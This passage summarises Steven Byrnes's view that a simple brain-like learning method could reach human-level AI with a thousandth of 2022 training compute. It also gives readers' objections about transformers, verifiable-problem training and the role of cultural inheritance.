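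If people found this method, Byrnes thinks a machine could learn from scratch to human level with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Running at full speed on their matrix-multiplication circuits, ten H100 chips could do that in a little over three weeks, and a single RTX 4090 in just under four years. Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of work. He thinks the discovery will probably take 5 to 25 years but says that nobody knows.

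One of the readers' objections was that it is incoherent to argue for something simpler than a language model by pointing to the brain, which is messier. Byrnes could reply that the brain's learning method might be simple even if the brain itself is not, but he has no working example. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the cortex does, and he grants that the simulations based on them are unimpressive.

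Another reader thought the cortex might do roughly what transformers already do, which is build a model that predicts the world. On that view, the missing pieces are in other parts of the brain, and developers could add them to a language model. Someone else noted that several quite different designs have matched transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests the limit is the amount of data and computation. A third reader answered that the limit could equally come from what those designs have in common.

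Byrnes also believed that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, which made it unclear how they could go much beyond what people already know. One reply suggested that they could do so by practicing on problems whose answers a computer can check. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support this reply, at least where such checking is possible. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time. The proof that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, is 17 million lines long, so the example does not yet support Byrnes's point, though a shorter proof may exist.

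None of this rules out a simple core. But one reader asked how much of human achievement comes from the brain and how much from the books, tools and institutions left by earlier generations. People had essentially the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. A machine with the right learning method and a small memory might also need that inheritance, but it could keep most of it in a library and read what it needed.
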